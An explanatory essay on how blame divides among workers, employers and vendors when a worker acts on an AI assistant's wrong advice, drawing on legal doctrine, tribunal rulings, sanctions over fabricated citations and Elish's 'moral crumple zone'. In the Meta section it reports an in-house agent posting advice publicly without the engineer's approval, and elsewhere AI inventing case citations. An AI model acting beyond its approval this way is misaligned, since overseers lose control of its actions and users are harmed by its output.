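# Who bears blame when a worker follows an AI's advice into a violation

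## The parties, the kinds of blame and one case

Many workers now ask AI assistants how to do parts of their job. Here, an assistant is any AI system that answers a worker's questions or recommends actions, whether the employer supplied it or the worker found it. Sometimes a worker follows a wrong answer and the result is a violation, meaning a breach of company policy, a contract, a professional rule or the law. Responsibility might rest with the worker, the employer, the vendor (the company that builds the assistant or sells access to it), or a combination of them. The question is partly ethical and partly legal, and it is unsettled in both fields.

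### The Meta incident

In March 2026 Meta confirmed an incident that is a fairly simple example of the problem. The Information, a technology news outlet, first reported it, using internal messages and an incident report. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) added Meta's reply.

An employee at Meta posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse it. (An agent is an AI system that can take steps such as posting messages, as well as answer questions.) The agent posted its answer on the forum without asking the engineer, although only the engineer should have seen the answer. An employee then followed the advice, which was wrong. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, this was the person who had asked the question. For almost two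 hours, staff without authorisation could open sensitive company and user data. Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale.

Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled". Clayton said the agent had changed nothing in Meta's systems and had only posted bad advice, as a human could have done. Clayton attributed the damage to the engineer who acted on the advice, saying the incident would not have happened had the engineer "known better, or did other checks". The Verge answered that a human might have tested the advice further before sharing it. A human colleague who gives bad advice also carries part of the blame. Here the adviser was an agent and nobody had approved its post, so that part of the blame has to go to someone else or to no one. The advice may also have been only one of several causes, since Engadget reports that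 Meta's internal report listed additional, unspecified issues behind the breach.

Reports disagree on whether the employee knew that a machine had written the post. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *A Rogue AI Agent Triggered a Sev 1 Security Incident at Meta*, a short brief on a technology agency's site, the agent posted as the engineer and the reader took the answer for a human colleague's. But The Verge quotes Clayton as saying that the employee was "fully aware" of dealing with a bot, and Clayton cited a disclaimer in the footer and the employee's own reply in the thread. Clayton's phrase "the employee interacting with the system" could mean the engineer who ran the agent, but that engineer would hardly have needed a footer to know, so Clayton more likely meant the person who read the post. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, which summarises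 The Information's reporting, also mentions an AI label on the post. So the post very likely carried a label, and the employee probably knew. However, only Meta has said that the employee knew, and it had a reason to want that believed.

This matters because a worker who mistakes an answer for a colleague's is relying on ordinary trust between engineers, which few people would call careless. A worker who knows that a program wrote the answer has had a warning, but a weak one, because a footer identifying the source doesn't show which line of the advice is wrong.

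The label also affects how far the engineer who ran the agent is responsible for the advice. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published a legal statement on liability for AI harms in July 2026. According to Slaughter and May's summary, *New statement on liability for AI harms*, someone who only passes on AI output, presents it as such, and has no knowledge or belief about its content is probably not responsible for its accuracy. If the post had gone out under the engineer's name with no label, the engineer would look much more like the author of the advice.

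### Who the parties are

Four parties recur in these cases. The worker acts on the advice, though the Meta case also involves a second worker, the engineer who started the agent. The employer writes many of the rules that a worker can break, and is usually also the deployer, the organisation that puts an assistant into use. The vendor is often a chain of companies. The UK taskforce's statement distinguishes data providers, developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products run on), application developers and hosting suppliers. The fourth party is whoever suffers the harm, who may be a customer, a client, a stranger or the employer itself.

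In the Meta case, one company filled three of these roles. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, lists Meta as the alleged developer and deployer of the agent, and Meta and its users as the parties harmed. The case is therefore useful for examining how blame divides between a worker and a company, but poorly suited to examining how it divides between an employer and an outside vendor. That second question arises for most employers, because they buy their AI assistants or their staff bring them in.

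### Five things that people call blame

Moral judgement, meaning what people think of someone's conduct, is the loosest kind of blame. It needs no procedure, and a press statement can influence it. Frank Landymore, in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, and the Australian Computer Society, in *Meta, AWS blame human error after AI agents go rogue*, both read Clayton's words as shifting the blame to human error. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, focused on the organisation instead. In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, he observed that the agent had needed no privileged access to cause a breach, only a human who trusted its output, and that most organisations do not plan for this. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails.

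Employers impose workplace discipline, which ranges from compulsory retraining to dismissal, and only workers can be subject to it. The Verge's article mentions no discipline at Meta. Amazon, too, blamed human error after a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services that involved Kiro, an AI coding tool. ACS cites reports that developers had to take training afterwards.

Civil liability is a duty, enforceable in court, to pay the injured party, and it requires a loss that the law recognises. In the Meta case, a user seeking compensation for carelessness would struggle to show such a loss, because Engadget's source saw no evidence that anyone had used the access or made the data public.

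A regulator can impose a penalty even if no victim sues. In September 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) fined Meta's Irish company €91 million because it had stored some users' passwords on its internal systems without encryption. No outsider had received the passwords. The commission found that the company had lacked appropriate security measures and had failed to report and document the breach. The company bore the whole fine because the European data protection rules it broke put those duties on the organisation that controls the data. No regulator is known to have opened a case over the March 2026 incident, but the Meta fine shows that exposing data inside a company can be enough to justify a case.

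A contract can also determine who bears a loss, whether or not anyone was at fault. If a company has agreed to a liability cap that limits what its supplier owes to a year's fees, the company bears the rest of a larger loss even when the supplier made the mistake. Meta's agent was an in-house tool, so Meta had no obvious supplier to bill and presumably bore the cost of the clean-up itself.

One incident can put different kinds of blame on different parties. At Meta, the company's spokesperson publicly criticized an engineer, while any fine would have gone to the company. People who argue about who is "to blame" are often answering different questions. Someone can consistently believe that the employee should have checked, that Meta should not punish the employee, and that Meta should pay for whatever harm followed.

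### The legal terms in plain words

Tom Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that very few disputes over AI liability have reached the courts. Whittaker, a lawyer at Burges Salmon, belonged to the expert group behind the UK taskforce's statement. The statement is a clear account of how existing legal concepts apply to AI, but it leaves out data protection law and does not bind judges, as the law firm Pinsent Masons pointed out when the draft appeared. In the United States, the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars, has been working since October 2024 on its own principles, which it also means to ground in existing law.

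Negligence is carelessness that makes a person legally liable for the harm it causes. The injured party has to show that the other side owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in that position, and so caused harm of a foreseeable kind. Under the taskforce's reading, a careless user of AI will probably be liable for foreseeable harm, and so will the developer of a narrow-purpose application. The developer of a general-purpose model will usually not be liable for uses that it could not foresee or that others had not tested enough.

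When an AI system causes harm by acting on its own, by contrast, the taskforce thinks it highly likely that a developer or deployer would be held responsible, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The Meta incident fits this category only partly, because the agent posted on its own but a human made the change that exposed the data.

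The usual test of cause is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the careless act. Several people can meet that test at once. An engineer who follows a bad answer without checking it, a colleague who deploys an agent on a forum, and a company that allows the agent to post without approval may each have been necessary to the result. Whittaker adds that courts do not always apply the test rigidly and may instead ask whether someone materially contributed to the damage.

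Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its workers commit in the course of their work, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. It does not extend to an AI assistant, which is not a person in law and so cannot commit a wrong for which someone else answers. To hold the employer liable this way, the injured party must therefore first prove that a human employee acted wrongfully while using the AI, even if everyone involved thinks the company should bear the cost. An employer can also be negligent in its own right, for instance in how it tested or set up the tool, and some duties stay with an organisation whatever it delegates. Whittaker gives the example of a hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service, which cannot escape its duty to its patients by arguing that an outside developer caused the defect in an AI tool.

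Under strict product liability, a maker pays for harm from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. In English law as of mid-2026, this hardly applies to AI assistants. The governing statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, covers AI inside physical products such as robots, but software alone probably does not count as "goods". Slaughter and May note that the Act covers death, personal injury and damage to private property, which are not the typical results of bad office advice. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the statute. Until it changes, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", in the taskforce's words quoted by Freshfields, so a victim who cannot prove fault and has no contract to rely on generally gets no compensation.

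Under comparative fault, the usual American term, a court divides responsibility for a loss by percentage. English law has a related rule, contributory negligence, which reduces the damages of a claimant who was partly at fault. An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims, and it can undo the court's division.

Suppose a surveyor asks an AI assistant how much weight a warehouse floor can bear and passes on its wrong figure, and the client's machine falls through the floor, causing a £100,000 loss. A court finds the surveyor careless for not checking the figure, the vendor careless for selling the assistant for structural work without testing it, and the client careless for ignoring cracks in the floor. It assigns 50% of the blame to the surveyor, 30% to the vendor and 20% to the client. If each answers only for its own share, the vendor pays £30,000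 and the client bears £20,000 of the loss. The surveyor's firm pays the other £50,000 because it is vicariously liable for its employee, who pays nothing but may still lose the job. Now suppose the firm had also agreed to cover any claim against the vendor arising from the firm's use of the assistant. If that clause is valid and covers this claim, the firm must reimburse the vendor's £30,000 and pays £80,000 in total, although the court's division of blame is unchanged.

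### Supplied, tolerated or forbidden

How the assistant came into the workplace changes most of the arguments about responsibility. In Meta's case, the employer supplied the agent, had some say over what it could do and where it could post, and may have wanted staff to use it. Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* recalls a March 2026 New York Times column, which said that Meta was rewarding heavy users of AI tools and rebuking employees who held back. Meta has since reportedly dropped AI use from its performance criteria. A worker under that sort of pressure can cite it in their defense if accused of relying too much on an assistant.

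Elsewhere at Meta, an executive told a team to keep OpenClaw, a publicly available agent, off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. Clayton described Meta's in-house agent as similar to OpenClaw. Within the same few months, using the in-house agent could help an employee's review, while using OpenClaw on a regular work laptop could get the employee fired.

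A worker who uses a forbidden assistant has broken a rule before reading any of its answers, so discipline is easy to justify. That breach does less to settle who should compensate a customer, because the customer didn't know about the ban and couldn't enforce it.

An employer tolerates an assistant when it knows, or could easily find out, that staff use one, and neither approves nor bans it. The employer gets faster work without the expense of vetting the tool, and the worker cannot claim to have followed an instruction. A written ban that nobody enforces also comes to look like toleration. An employer's position can change quickly. At Valere, a software company in the same Wired report, an employee posted about OpenClaw on an internal channel for new tools in late January 2026, and the company's president promptly banned it. A week later the chief executive let the research team run it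 on an old computer to look for flaws.

### Plausible advice and plain breaches

The content of the advice matters as much as where the assistant came from. Suppose an assistant tells a payroll clerk that a tax form is due on the 30th when it is due on the 20th. The clerk asked because the date was unfamiliar, and nothing in the answer reveals the mistake. If the assistant instead tells the clerk to backdate the form, the clerk needs no expertise to see that this is wrong, and "the assistant told me to" sounds much weaker as an excuse.

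Most real advice lies between the two, and where it falls depends on the reader. A tax adviser should catch a wrong deadline that a clerk would miss. The law accounts for this by judging professionals against competent members of the same profession. According to Whittaker, a professional can be negligent for using an unsuitable model or failing to validate its output, but also for not using AI where a competent colleague would have. Avoiding AI assistants altogether may therefore not be safe either.

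The Meta advice is hard to place on this scale. The Verge describes it only as inaccurate technical information. Clayton's statement about an engineer who had "known better" could mean one with ordinary competence or one with rare knowledge of that particular system.

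## The case for holding the worker responsible

Meta's spokesperson put responsibility for the March 2026 incident on the engineer who acted on the AI's advice, saying that other checks would have prevented it. Employment lawyers and HR advisers often take the same position, and courts apply a strict version of it to lawyers.

### The assistant as a work tool

In Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026), Vanessa Lapointe, a partner at the Canadian law firm Borden Ladner Gervais, calls AI an ordinary work tool. She thinks employers should handle an incident involving AI as they would the misuse of any other equipment. Nobody excuses an accountant for a wrong total just because a spreadsheet produced it, since the accountant chose the formula and sent out the result. Lapointe grants that misusing AI is not quite like misusing a company vehicle, but thinks the same principles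 apply.

Comparing an AI assistant to a spreadsheet works better for calculation than for advice, because a spreadsheet doesn't recommend anything. An assistant that tells a clerk which form to file is doing what a supervisor or a reference book used to do, and few people would blame a clerk for trusting either. Someone who holds the worker responsible can answer that a clerk who knows a reference book contains mistakes has to be more careful with it, and that by 2026 an office worker can hardly claim never to have heard that AI assistants make things up.

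The worker also chose to act on the wrong answer, and could have stopped, asked a colleague or read the policy first. Workers often know things the assistant does not, such as what the firm has promised a client. This is probably the strongest part of the argument, although it assumes that the worker had time to check and somewhere to look.

Only people and organisations can be held responsible for a violation. An employer cannot discipline an AI assistant, and the Australian practice Stacks Law Firm notes that claimants in Australia cannot sue one. A worker who expects to be held responsible for the result has a reason to check it. But courts can also make the employer and the vendor pay, so the software's inability to bear responsibility does not by itself show that the worker should. The case for blaming the worker in particular has to rest on the worker's choice and on what the worker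 could have checked.

Barry Phillips, a barrister by training, chairs the employment-law training company Legal Island. In *Workplace Misuse of AI* (2026), he tells HR departments that failing to check AI output is a performance issue, because "if you sign your name to it, you own every word". He classes using AI to deceive, for instance by fabricating material, as misconduct. Employers usually respond to poor performance with a warning, while serious misconduct can justify immediate dismissal.

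### When discipline is fair

Lapointe says an employer should have a policy and train staff in it before disciplining a worker. The policy should list the approved tools, limit what staff may enter into them, require a human to review the output before anyone acts on it, and explain what to do when something goes wrong. Once those conditions are met, she asks whether the worker followed the policy, used judgement and double-checked the information.

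She thinks it is fair, for example, to discipline an employee who pastes a hallucination (false output presented as fact) unread into a message to a client and causes a critical mistake, even if the company had approved the tool. An employee who followed the policy, checked the answer and still got it wrong is in a different position. She also advises against automatic suspension or termination for particular mistakes, and wants employers to investigate the facts as they would in any other disciplinary matter.

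On this account, the worker is responsible for carelessness, not simply for a bad result. Disciplining the payroll clerk whose AI assistant gives the wrong tax deadline is fair if the employer has trained the clerk to confirm every date on the tax authority's website and the clerk skips that step. Discipline is unfair if the clerk checks the website but the date there is outdated. The remarks by Meta's spokesperson do not show whether the company had a rule about testing an agent's advice before acting on it, or had trained the employee to follow one.

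Employment law in many countries sets similar conditions. In Australia, the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, decides whether a dismissal was harsh, unjust or unreasonable. The statutory criteria include whether the employer had warned the worker about unsatisfactory performance before the dismissal, the size of the business, any lack of HR specialists, and anything else the commission considers relevant. If Phillips is right that unchecked output is a performance issue, the lack of an earlier warning counts against an employer who dismisses someone over a first unchecked answer.

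Many workplaces would fail Lapointe's test at the start. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Nearly Half of Canadian Workers Have No Employer Guidance* (2026) reports that nearly half of Canadian office workers have received no guidance from their employer on using AI safely. Stacks Law Firm cites an Australian survey by 9News in which two-thirds of AI users did not know whether their employer had an AI policy.

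Some workers break rules they know about. *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that almost one in ten UK workers have used an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. *Australian office staff flout AI rules, study finds* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that many of the 250 Australian office staff surveyed by the software company PagerDuty were risking disciplinary action by putting customer data and confidential files into public AI tools.

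These surveys count broken or missing rules, not punishments, so they cannot show how often employers discipline people for misusing AI. An IBM survey comes a little closer to measuring this. In it, 43% of employees said they take the blame when AI goes wrong, but Lapointe warns against equating "being blamed" with unfair discipline.

### Dismissals that courts and tribunals reviewed

A case from the Chaoyang District People's Court in Beijing shows how much the employer's rules matter. Ms Wu was a legal officer at an insurance company, and her work included compliance audits. In July 2024 she uploaded a table of audit problems to an outside AI platform to help her analyse the data and make slides. A month later the company dismissed her for a serious breach of its information security rules and withheld her bonuses. CCTV News (央视新闻), in *法治在线* (2026), reports that an arbitration panel cancelled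 the dismissal and that both sides then went to court.

The company argued that Ms Wu had signed confidentiality agreements and attended security training, and that as a member of the legal and compliance department she owed a higher duty than ordinary staff. The platform kept users' data to improve its models, so the company believed the upload created a serious risk of a leak. Ms Wu replied that her superiors had recommended the tool several times, that the table, which she had compiled herself, contained no sensitive information, and that no rule banned outside AI tools.

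Ms Wu won her case. The presiding judge, Chai Xu, explained the reasoning to Hu Ning (胡宁, 2026) in *员工用AI辅助办公被辞退*, a report for China Youth Daily. The company's rules punished only deliberate breaches, and Ms Wu had been trying to do her job better. The company had neither banned outside AI tools nor trained staff to use them. It also could not prove that the spreadsheet, which summarised possible problems in a few words each, was core confidential information, or that uploading it had caused any loss. The court ordered the company to continue her contract and pay her just over 46,000 yuan in lost wages and bonuses. A higher court dismissed the company's appeal.

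According to Chai, a dismissal for serious breach of company rules requires a worker at fault, a clear rule that the worker broke, and actual harm or a major risk of it. This resembles Lapointe's test, with harm added. In the Workers' Daily (工人日报) article *员工用AI辅助办公，出错谁担责？* (2026), He Ping, a law professor at Wuhan University of Technology, draws a more general principle from the case: an employer may not hold staff to a rule it did not state beforehand.

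However, Ms Wu's alleged violation was sharing a file, and no wrong answer misled her. The judgment is therefore relevant to how courts test discipline for using AI, but much less so to how carefully a worker must read an assistant's output. Zhou Yuan, who teaches law at the Beijing Institute of Technology, told Workers' Daily that an employee who passes hallucinated information to a client without reviewing it might still be dismissed for fault.

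Marcus Wibmer, an Australian developer, had worked for Fujifilm Data Management Solutions in Sydney for more than a decade when a colleague criticised his work in May 2025. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, Wibmer complained of bullying, then turned down the colleague's offer of an apology. He later sent managers a series of long emails, drafted with AI, that added complaints about sexual harassment, the dress code and natural justice. Fujifilm dismissed him that August, describing him as "ungovernable".

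In March 2026 the Fair Work Commission upheld the dismissal. Deputy President Tony Slevin found the emails "combative and demanding" in tone and out of proportion to the dispute. He also thought AI had given Wibmer "a false sense of security" about whether such messages were acceptable at work, but this did not save Wibmer's job. Wibmer had told the commission that he reviewed and edited the drafts himself and accepted responsibility for them. According to FairWork Mate's *the Applicant v Fujifilm Data Management Solutions Pty Ltd* (2026), a summary on an Australian employment-law site, the commission's Full Bench refused him permission to appeal because he had not presented an arguable case of error.

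The ruling fits the view that an assistant is a tool. A developer who had written the same emails without one would probably also have lost, since Fujifilm objected to months of conduct, not to the software. Because the case involved months of conduct, the ruling is weak evidence about a worker who makes one honest mistake on an assistant's advice.

That situation is closer to a case Stacks Law Firm describes, in which a South Australian paralegal used AI to write court submissions. They reached the court unchecked and full of errors. The mistakes harmed both the solicitor and the barrister on the case, and the paralegal lost her job. According to an ABC News headline that the firm cites, the lawyers were also facing their regulators.

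Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, describes a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother in an assault case. The officer asked for the most "tear-jerking" victim statement possible, to get the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice, and the force took the officer off frontline duty. Copilot did what the officer asked, so there was no bad advice to blame. In Phillips's terms this looks like misconduct, and the argument for holding the worker responsible is easiest to make here.

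### Lawyers answer for what they sign

The most developed body of practice concerns lawyers who file AI-invented citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Courts have since settled on the rule that the lawyer who signs a document answers for everything in it.

*Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), from the California Court of Appeal, illustrates the rule. A leasing agent had lost at least 25 claims against a company, including wrongful termination, because he was an independent contractor and not an employee. The appeal court agreed and called the case straightforward. It published its opinion only "as a warning", because the agent's lawyer had used generative AI to draft the briefs and nearly all the legal quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. According to the employment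 lawyer Tony Oncidi, 21 of the 23 citations were wrong. The lawyer had attributed words or subjects to cases that did not contain them, and had cited some cases that do not exist.

The court fined the lawyer $10,000, told him to give his client a copy of the opinion, and had another sent to the State Bar. It did not award the money to the other side, whose lawyers had apparently not noticed the fabrications until the court raised them. Oncidi concludes that courts will no longer accept ignorance of how these tools work as an excuse.

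The number of such cases has grown quickly. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It held an estimated 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 the total was 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

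Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill counted 885 American entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Courts had imposed a professional sanction in 116 of those 587. The median sum was $3,000 among the lawyer entries that gave one. The database includes warnings, so its total overstates how many people courts have punished. It cannot show how often fabricated citations go unnoticed.

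Courts have rejected several excuses that other workers might also try. One is that the tool came from a reputable supplier. In *Farris* (2026), a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a product sold to the legal profession, and a federal appeals court said that the risk remains even with tools from "trusted legal technology providers". Another excuse is inexperience. *Beyond the Mirage* (New York State Bar Association, 2026) describes *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect*, in which the court fined a junior lawyer $1,000 even though she had joined the bar only in 2024.

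Judges have disagreed about whether the lack of a prior warning should reduce a lawyer's punishment. In *McCarthy v. United States Drug Enforcement Agency* (2026), the majority limited the punishment for a lawyer's erroneous citations and misleading summaries to a reprimand, because the court had not previously cautioned lawyers about unverified AI research. A dissenting judge thought no warning was necessary. The majority's reasoning is close to He Ping's principle about employers, although lawyers had a duty to check their sources long before AI.

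A lawyer's conduct after the mistake is discovered also affects the penalty. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the court imposed a $2,500 sanction and said it would probably have been lighter if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. Some of the harsher penalties are therefore for evasion as well as careless reading.

The rule extends beyond the person who used the tool. In *Cassata* the court also fined the supervising lawyer $1,000 and ordered the firm to pay $8,000 in the other side's fees and expenses, because both had a duty to supervise. Clients can lose too, as in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* (2026), where a federal court entered judgment against a defendant because its lawyer kept filing invented citations. This practice is the best precedent for holding the worker responsible, but it also holds the worker's superiors responsible, and some of the burden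 falls on people who did nothing wrong.

The rule is also easier to justify for lawyers than for most workers. A lawyer can find out in minutes whether a cited case exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for doing so from Free Law Project, an American non-profit. Lawyers also have years of training and a licence that depends on their competence. A warehouse supervisor who asks an assistant how long a driver may work without a break has none of this. It would be reasonable to expect the supervisor to look up the limit if the employer had said where to find it, but an employer who wants workers to check advice as carefully as lawyers do has to give them similar means of checking it.

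### Relying on wrong advice

A worker who followed an assistant's advice may say, "I asked, and it told me this was allowed." Ignorance of the law is generally no excuse, but some legal systems make an exception for people who relied on wrong official advice. The Supreme Court of Canada set out the conditions in *Lévis (City) v. Tétreault* (2006). The accused must have considered the legal consequences of the act, made a mistake about the law, and obtained and relied on advice from an appropriate official that was reasonable but wrong. American courts recognise a similar defence, entrapment by estoppel. The defence exists because it is unfair for a state to tell people that something is lawful and then punish them for doing it.

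A public chatbot fails this test because it is not an official and its vendor has no authority over the rule. People who trusted one in their own employment disputes have received little sympathy. Carolino (2026) reports in *FCFCOA denies unlawful termination claim* that an Australian man who put "blind faith" in an AI "legal expert" lost his case. The judge said his reliance on a misleading list of evidence came close to contempt of court.

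A worker has a stronger excuse when the wrong advice comes from her employer's own policy assistant. Suppose a buyer asks the company's assistant whether she may accept a £200 hamper from a supplier. It answers that gifts under £250 need no approval, so she accepts, but the written limit is £50. The company wrote the rule and chose the assistant to explain it, and now wants to punish her for believing the explanation. Nearly every condition of the Canadian test has a counterpart here, and the fairness argument behind the test applies almost unchanged.

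An official who gives advice has authority to speak for the state, whereas nobody at the company approved this particular answer. The employer may also have put a notice on the assistant telling staff to check answers against the policy. If the policy was one click away, the buyer's reliance on the assistant looks less reasonable, particularly for an expensive gift. But such a notice should not rule out every excuse. An employer that expects staff to read the full policy after each answer gets little use from the assistant, and if managers know that nobody does so, the notice mainly serves to shift blame to staff.

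The Chaoyang judgment gives the buyer some support, since the court counted the superiors' recommendation of the AI tool in Ms Wu's favour. A recommendation to use a tool is weaker than a promise that its answers are right, but a worker doesn't need a formal defence at a disciplinary hearing. In Australia the commission can weigh any matter it considers relevant, and it seems plainly relevant that the employer's own system gave the wrong answer.

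The argument is much weaker when the rule comes from outside the company. An employer can forgive a breach of its own gift policy, but it cannot permit a breach of tax law. If the same assistant told a clerk that backdating a tax form was acceptable, the clerk would have no official advice to rely on, because the employer is not the tax authority. A manager's instruction would not normally excuse the clerk either, so it would be odd if advice from the manager's software did.

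In American law, a lawyer's advice usually serves as evidence that the accused lacked the intent the offence requires. To rely on it, the accused must have sought the advice in good faith, told the lawyer all the relevant facts and followed the advice. But an AI assistant is not a lawyer, owes no professional duties and may never ask for the fact that would have changed its answer.

The closest ruling also gives some support to holding the worker responsible. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge held that legal privilege did not protect a criminal defendant's exchanges with the AI model Claude. NYSBA notes that the defendant had not used Claude at a lawyer's request. The law firm Epstein Becker Green attributes the result to the tool's terms of service and privacy policy, so the outcome might differ for a confidential in-house assistant. Privilege is a separate question from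 whether relying on AI advice excuses a worker, but the ruling makes it harder to argue that a chatbot stands in for a lawyer.

An honest belief can still matter even if it came from a chatbot. Where a rule punishes only deliberate breaches, as the insurance company's rules did, a worker who sincerely trusted a wrong answer has not broken it deliberately. The chat record may settle whether the trust was sincere, because it shows whether the worker asked an open question or, like the police officer, told the tool what to produce. If the rule punishes carelessness, the worker also has to show that trusting the answer was reasonable.

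A breach of contract usually requires neither intent nor carelessness, so relying on an assistant is no defence. According to Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026), Nippon Life Insurance Company of America has tried to shift the blame in one such case to the vendor by suing OpenAI for interfering with a contract. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT led a woman to break a settlement agreement by encouraging her to reopen her case.

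## The case that workers are blamed for failures they could not control

The argument for holding the worker responsible assumes that the worker could have caught the mistake. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined accidents in which the people blamed had only limited control. Her cases come from nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars, not offices, but they are relevant to bad advice because in the two she examines most closely, the operators were partly reacting to misleading signals from the equipment.

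### Elish's argument

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by folding up in a crash. In Elish's metaphor, the human is the crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure and protecting the technology's reputation.

When an organisation automates a task, most of the control moves to the software and the people who designed it, but the rules about responsibility stay the same. American aviation rules, for instance, still make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, although software controls most of a typical flight. When something goes wrong, people look for an error, and Elish observes that "human error" generally means the operator's error, not the designer's.

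Certification can make workers more likely to be blamed. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If a confusing handover then causes an accident, the autopilot has still met its specification, and only the pilot is left to blame.

Elish says a crumple zone can arise by accident or by intention. She does not oppose automation, and notes that it has made flying much safer. She writes about how the public and the press assign blame, mainly in the United States, rather than who is legally liable. But she thinks the two are connected, partly because people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. For example, a dismissed worker who accepts that the mistake was "human error" may never contest the dismissal.

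### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve had opened as intended but then stuck open, so cooling water drained out of the reactor. According to the official inquiry, the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators thought the light meant that the valve had closed.

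The operators did not heed other evidence, but it was hard to interpret. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. No instrument showed directly that the cooling water was turning to steam. The operators thought the system was overfilling, so they cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The commission found that the core would have escaped damage if they had not reduced the cooling.

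The operators at Three Mile Island turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but other people had known that this could happen. Thirteen months earlier, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, had warned that operators at another plant had made the same mistake. He urged the company to send out clear instructions, but it sent none. An operator at Three Mile Island had also complained about the control room after an incident in April 1978, and the utility changed nothing.

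Within two weeks of the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming it "primarily on human error". Elish also cites an Associated Press story that mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had kept the cooling on, but thought this did "not speak to the fundamental causes", which included poor training, confusing procedures and ignored warnings.

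Elish is a little unfair to the Kemeny Commission, which investigated the Three Mile Island accident. She acknowledges that it found systemic problems, but she quotes its remark that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor as an example of blame falling on the operators. In the next sentence, the commission extends those failures to the plant's management and the regulator. Three Mile Island is good evidence that the press blamed the operators, but much weaker evidence that the official inquiry did.

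### Air France Flight 447

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and so did the protection that normally prevents a pilot from stalling the plane (flying at so steep an angle that the wings lose lift). The two relatively young pilots at the controls had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus aircraft, where pilots monitor more than they fly.

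One of the pilots pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. A voice warning announced the stall, so the pilots had the information they needed, and the standard remedy is to push the nose down. But as the angle grew extreme, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was correct, the warning started again. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

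Elish writes that the pilots should have had the knowledge and the time to recover, but she objects that they received a disproportionate share of the blame. French investigators described a combination of causes, including training and the feedback the pilots got from the aircraft, while American news outlets led with the pilots' loss of "cognitive control". CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

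The French courts have since moved some of the blame from the pilots to Airbus and Air France. A lower court acquitted both companies in 2023. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), it found that they had been imprudent but saw no indisputable causal link to the crash. On 21 May 2026 the appeal court, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026), convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It found that Airbus had underestimated how serious the sensor failures were and had not kept airlines properly informed. It also found that Air France had failed to train its crews for this situation or to act on similar incidents they had experienced in 2008 and 2009. The court rejected outright the defence's argument that only the pilots' mistakes had caused the crash.

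DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". In its own summary, the court said their faults contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths, so the crew's actions could still have been a more direct cause. The president of the victims' association told reporters that the ruling had "rehabilitated" the pilots, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal, so the ruling may not be final.

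It took almost 17 years, a deep-sea search and two trials to get this far. Hardly any office mistakes are investigated that way, so the first explanation is more likely to stand.

### When a worker who follows advice is a crumple zone

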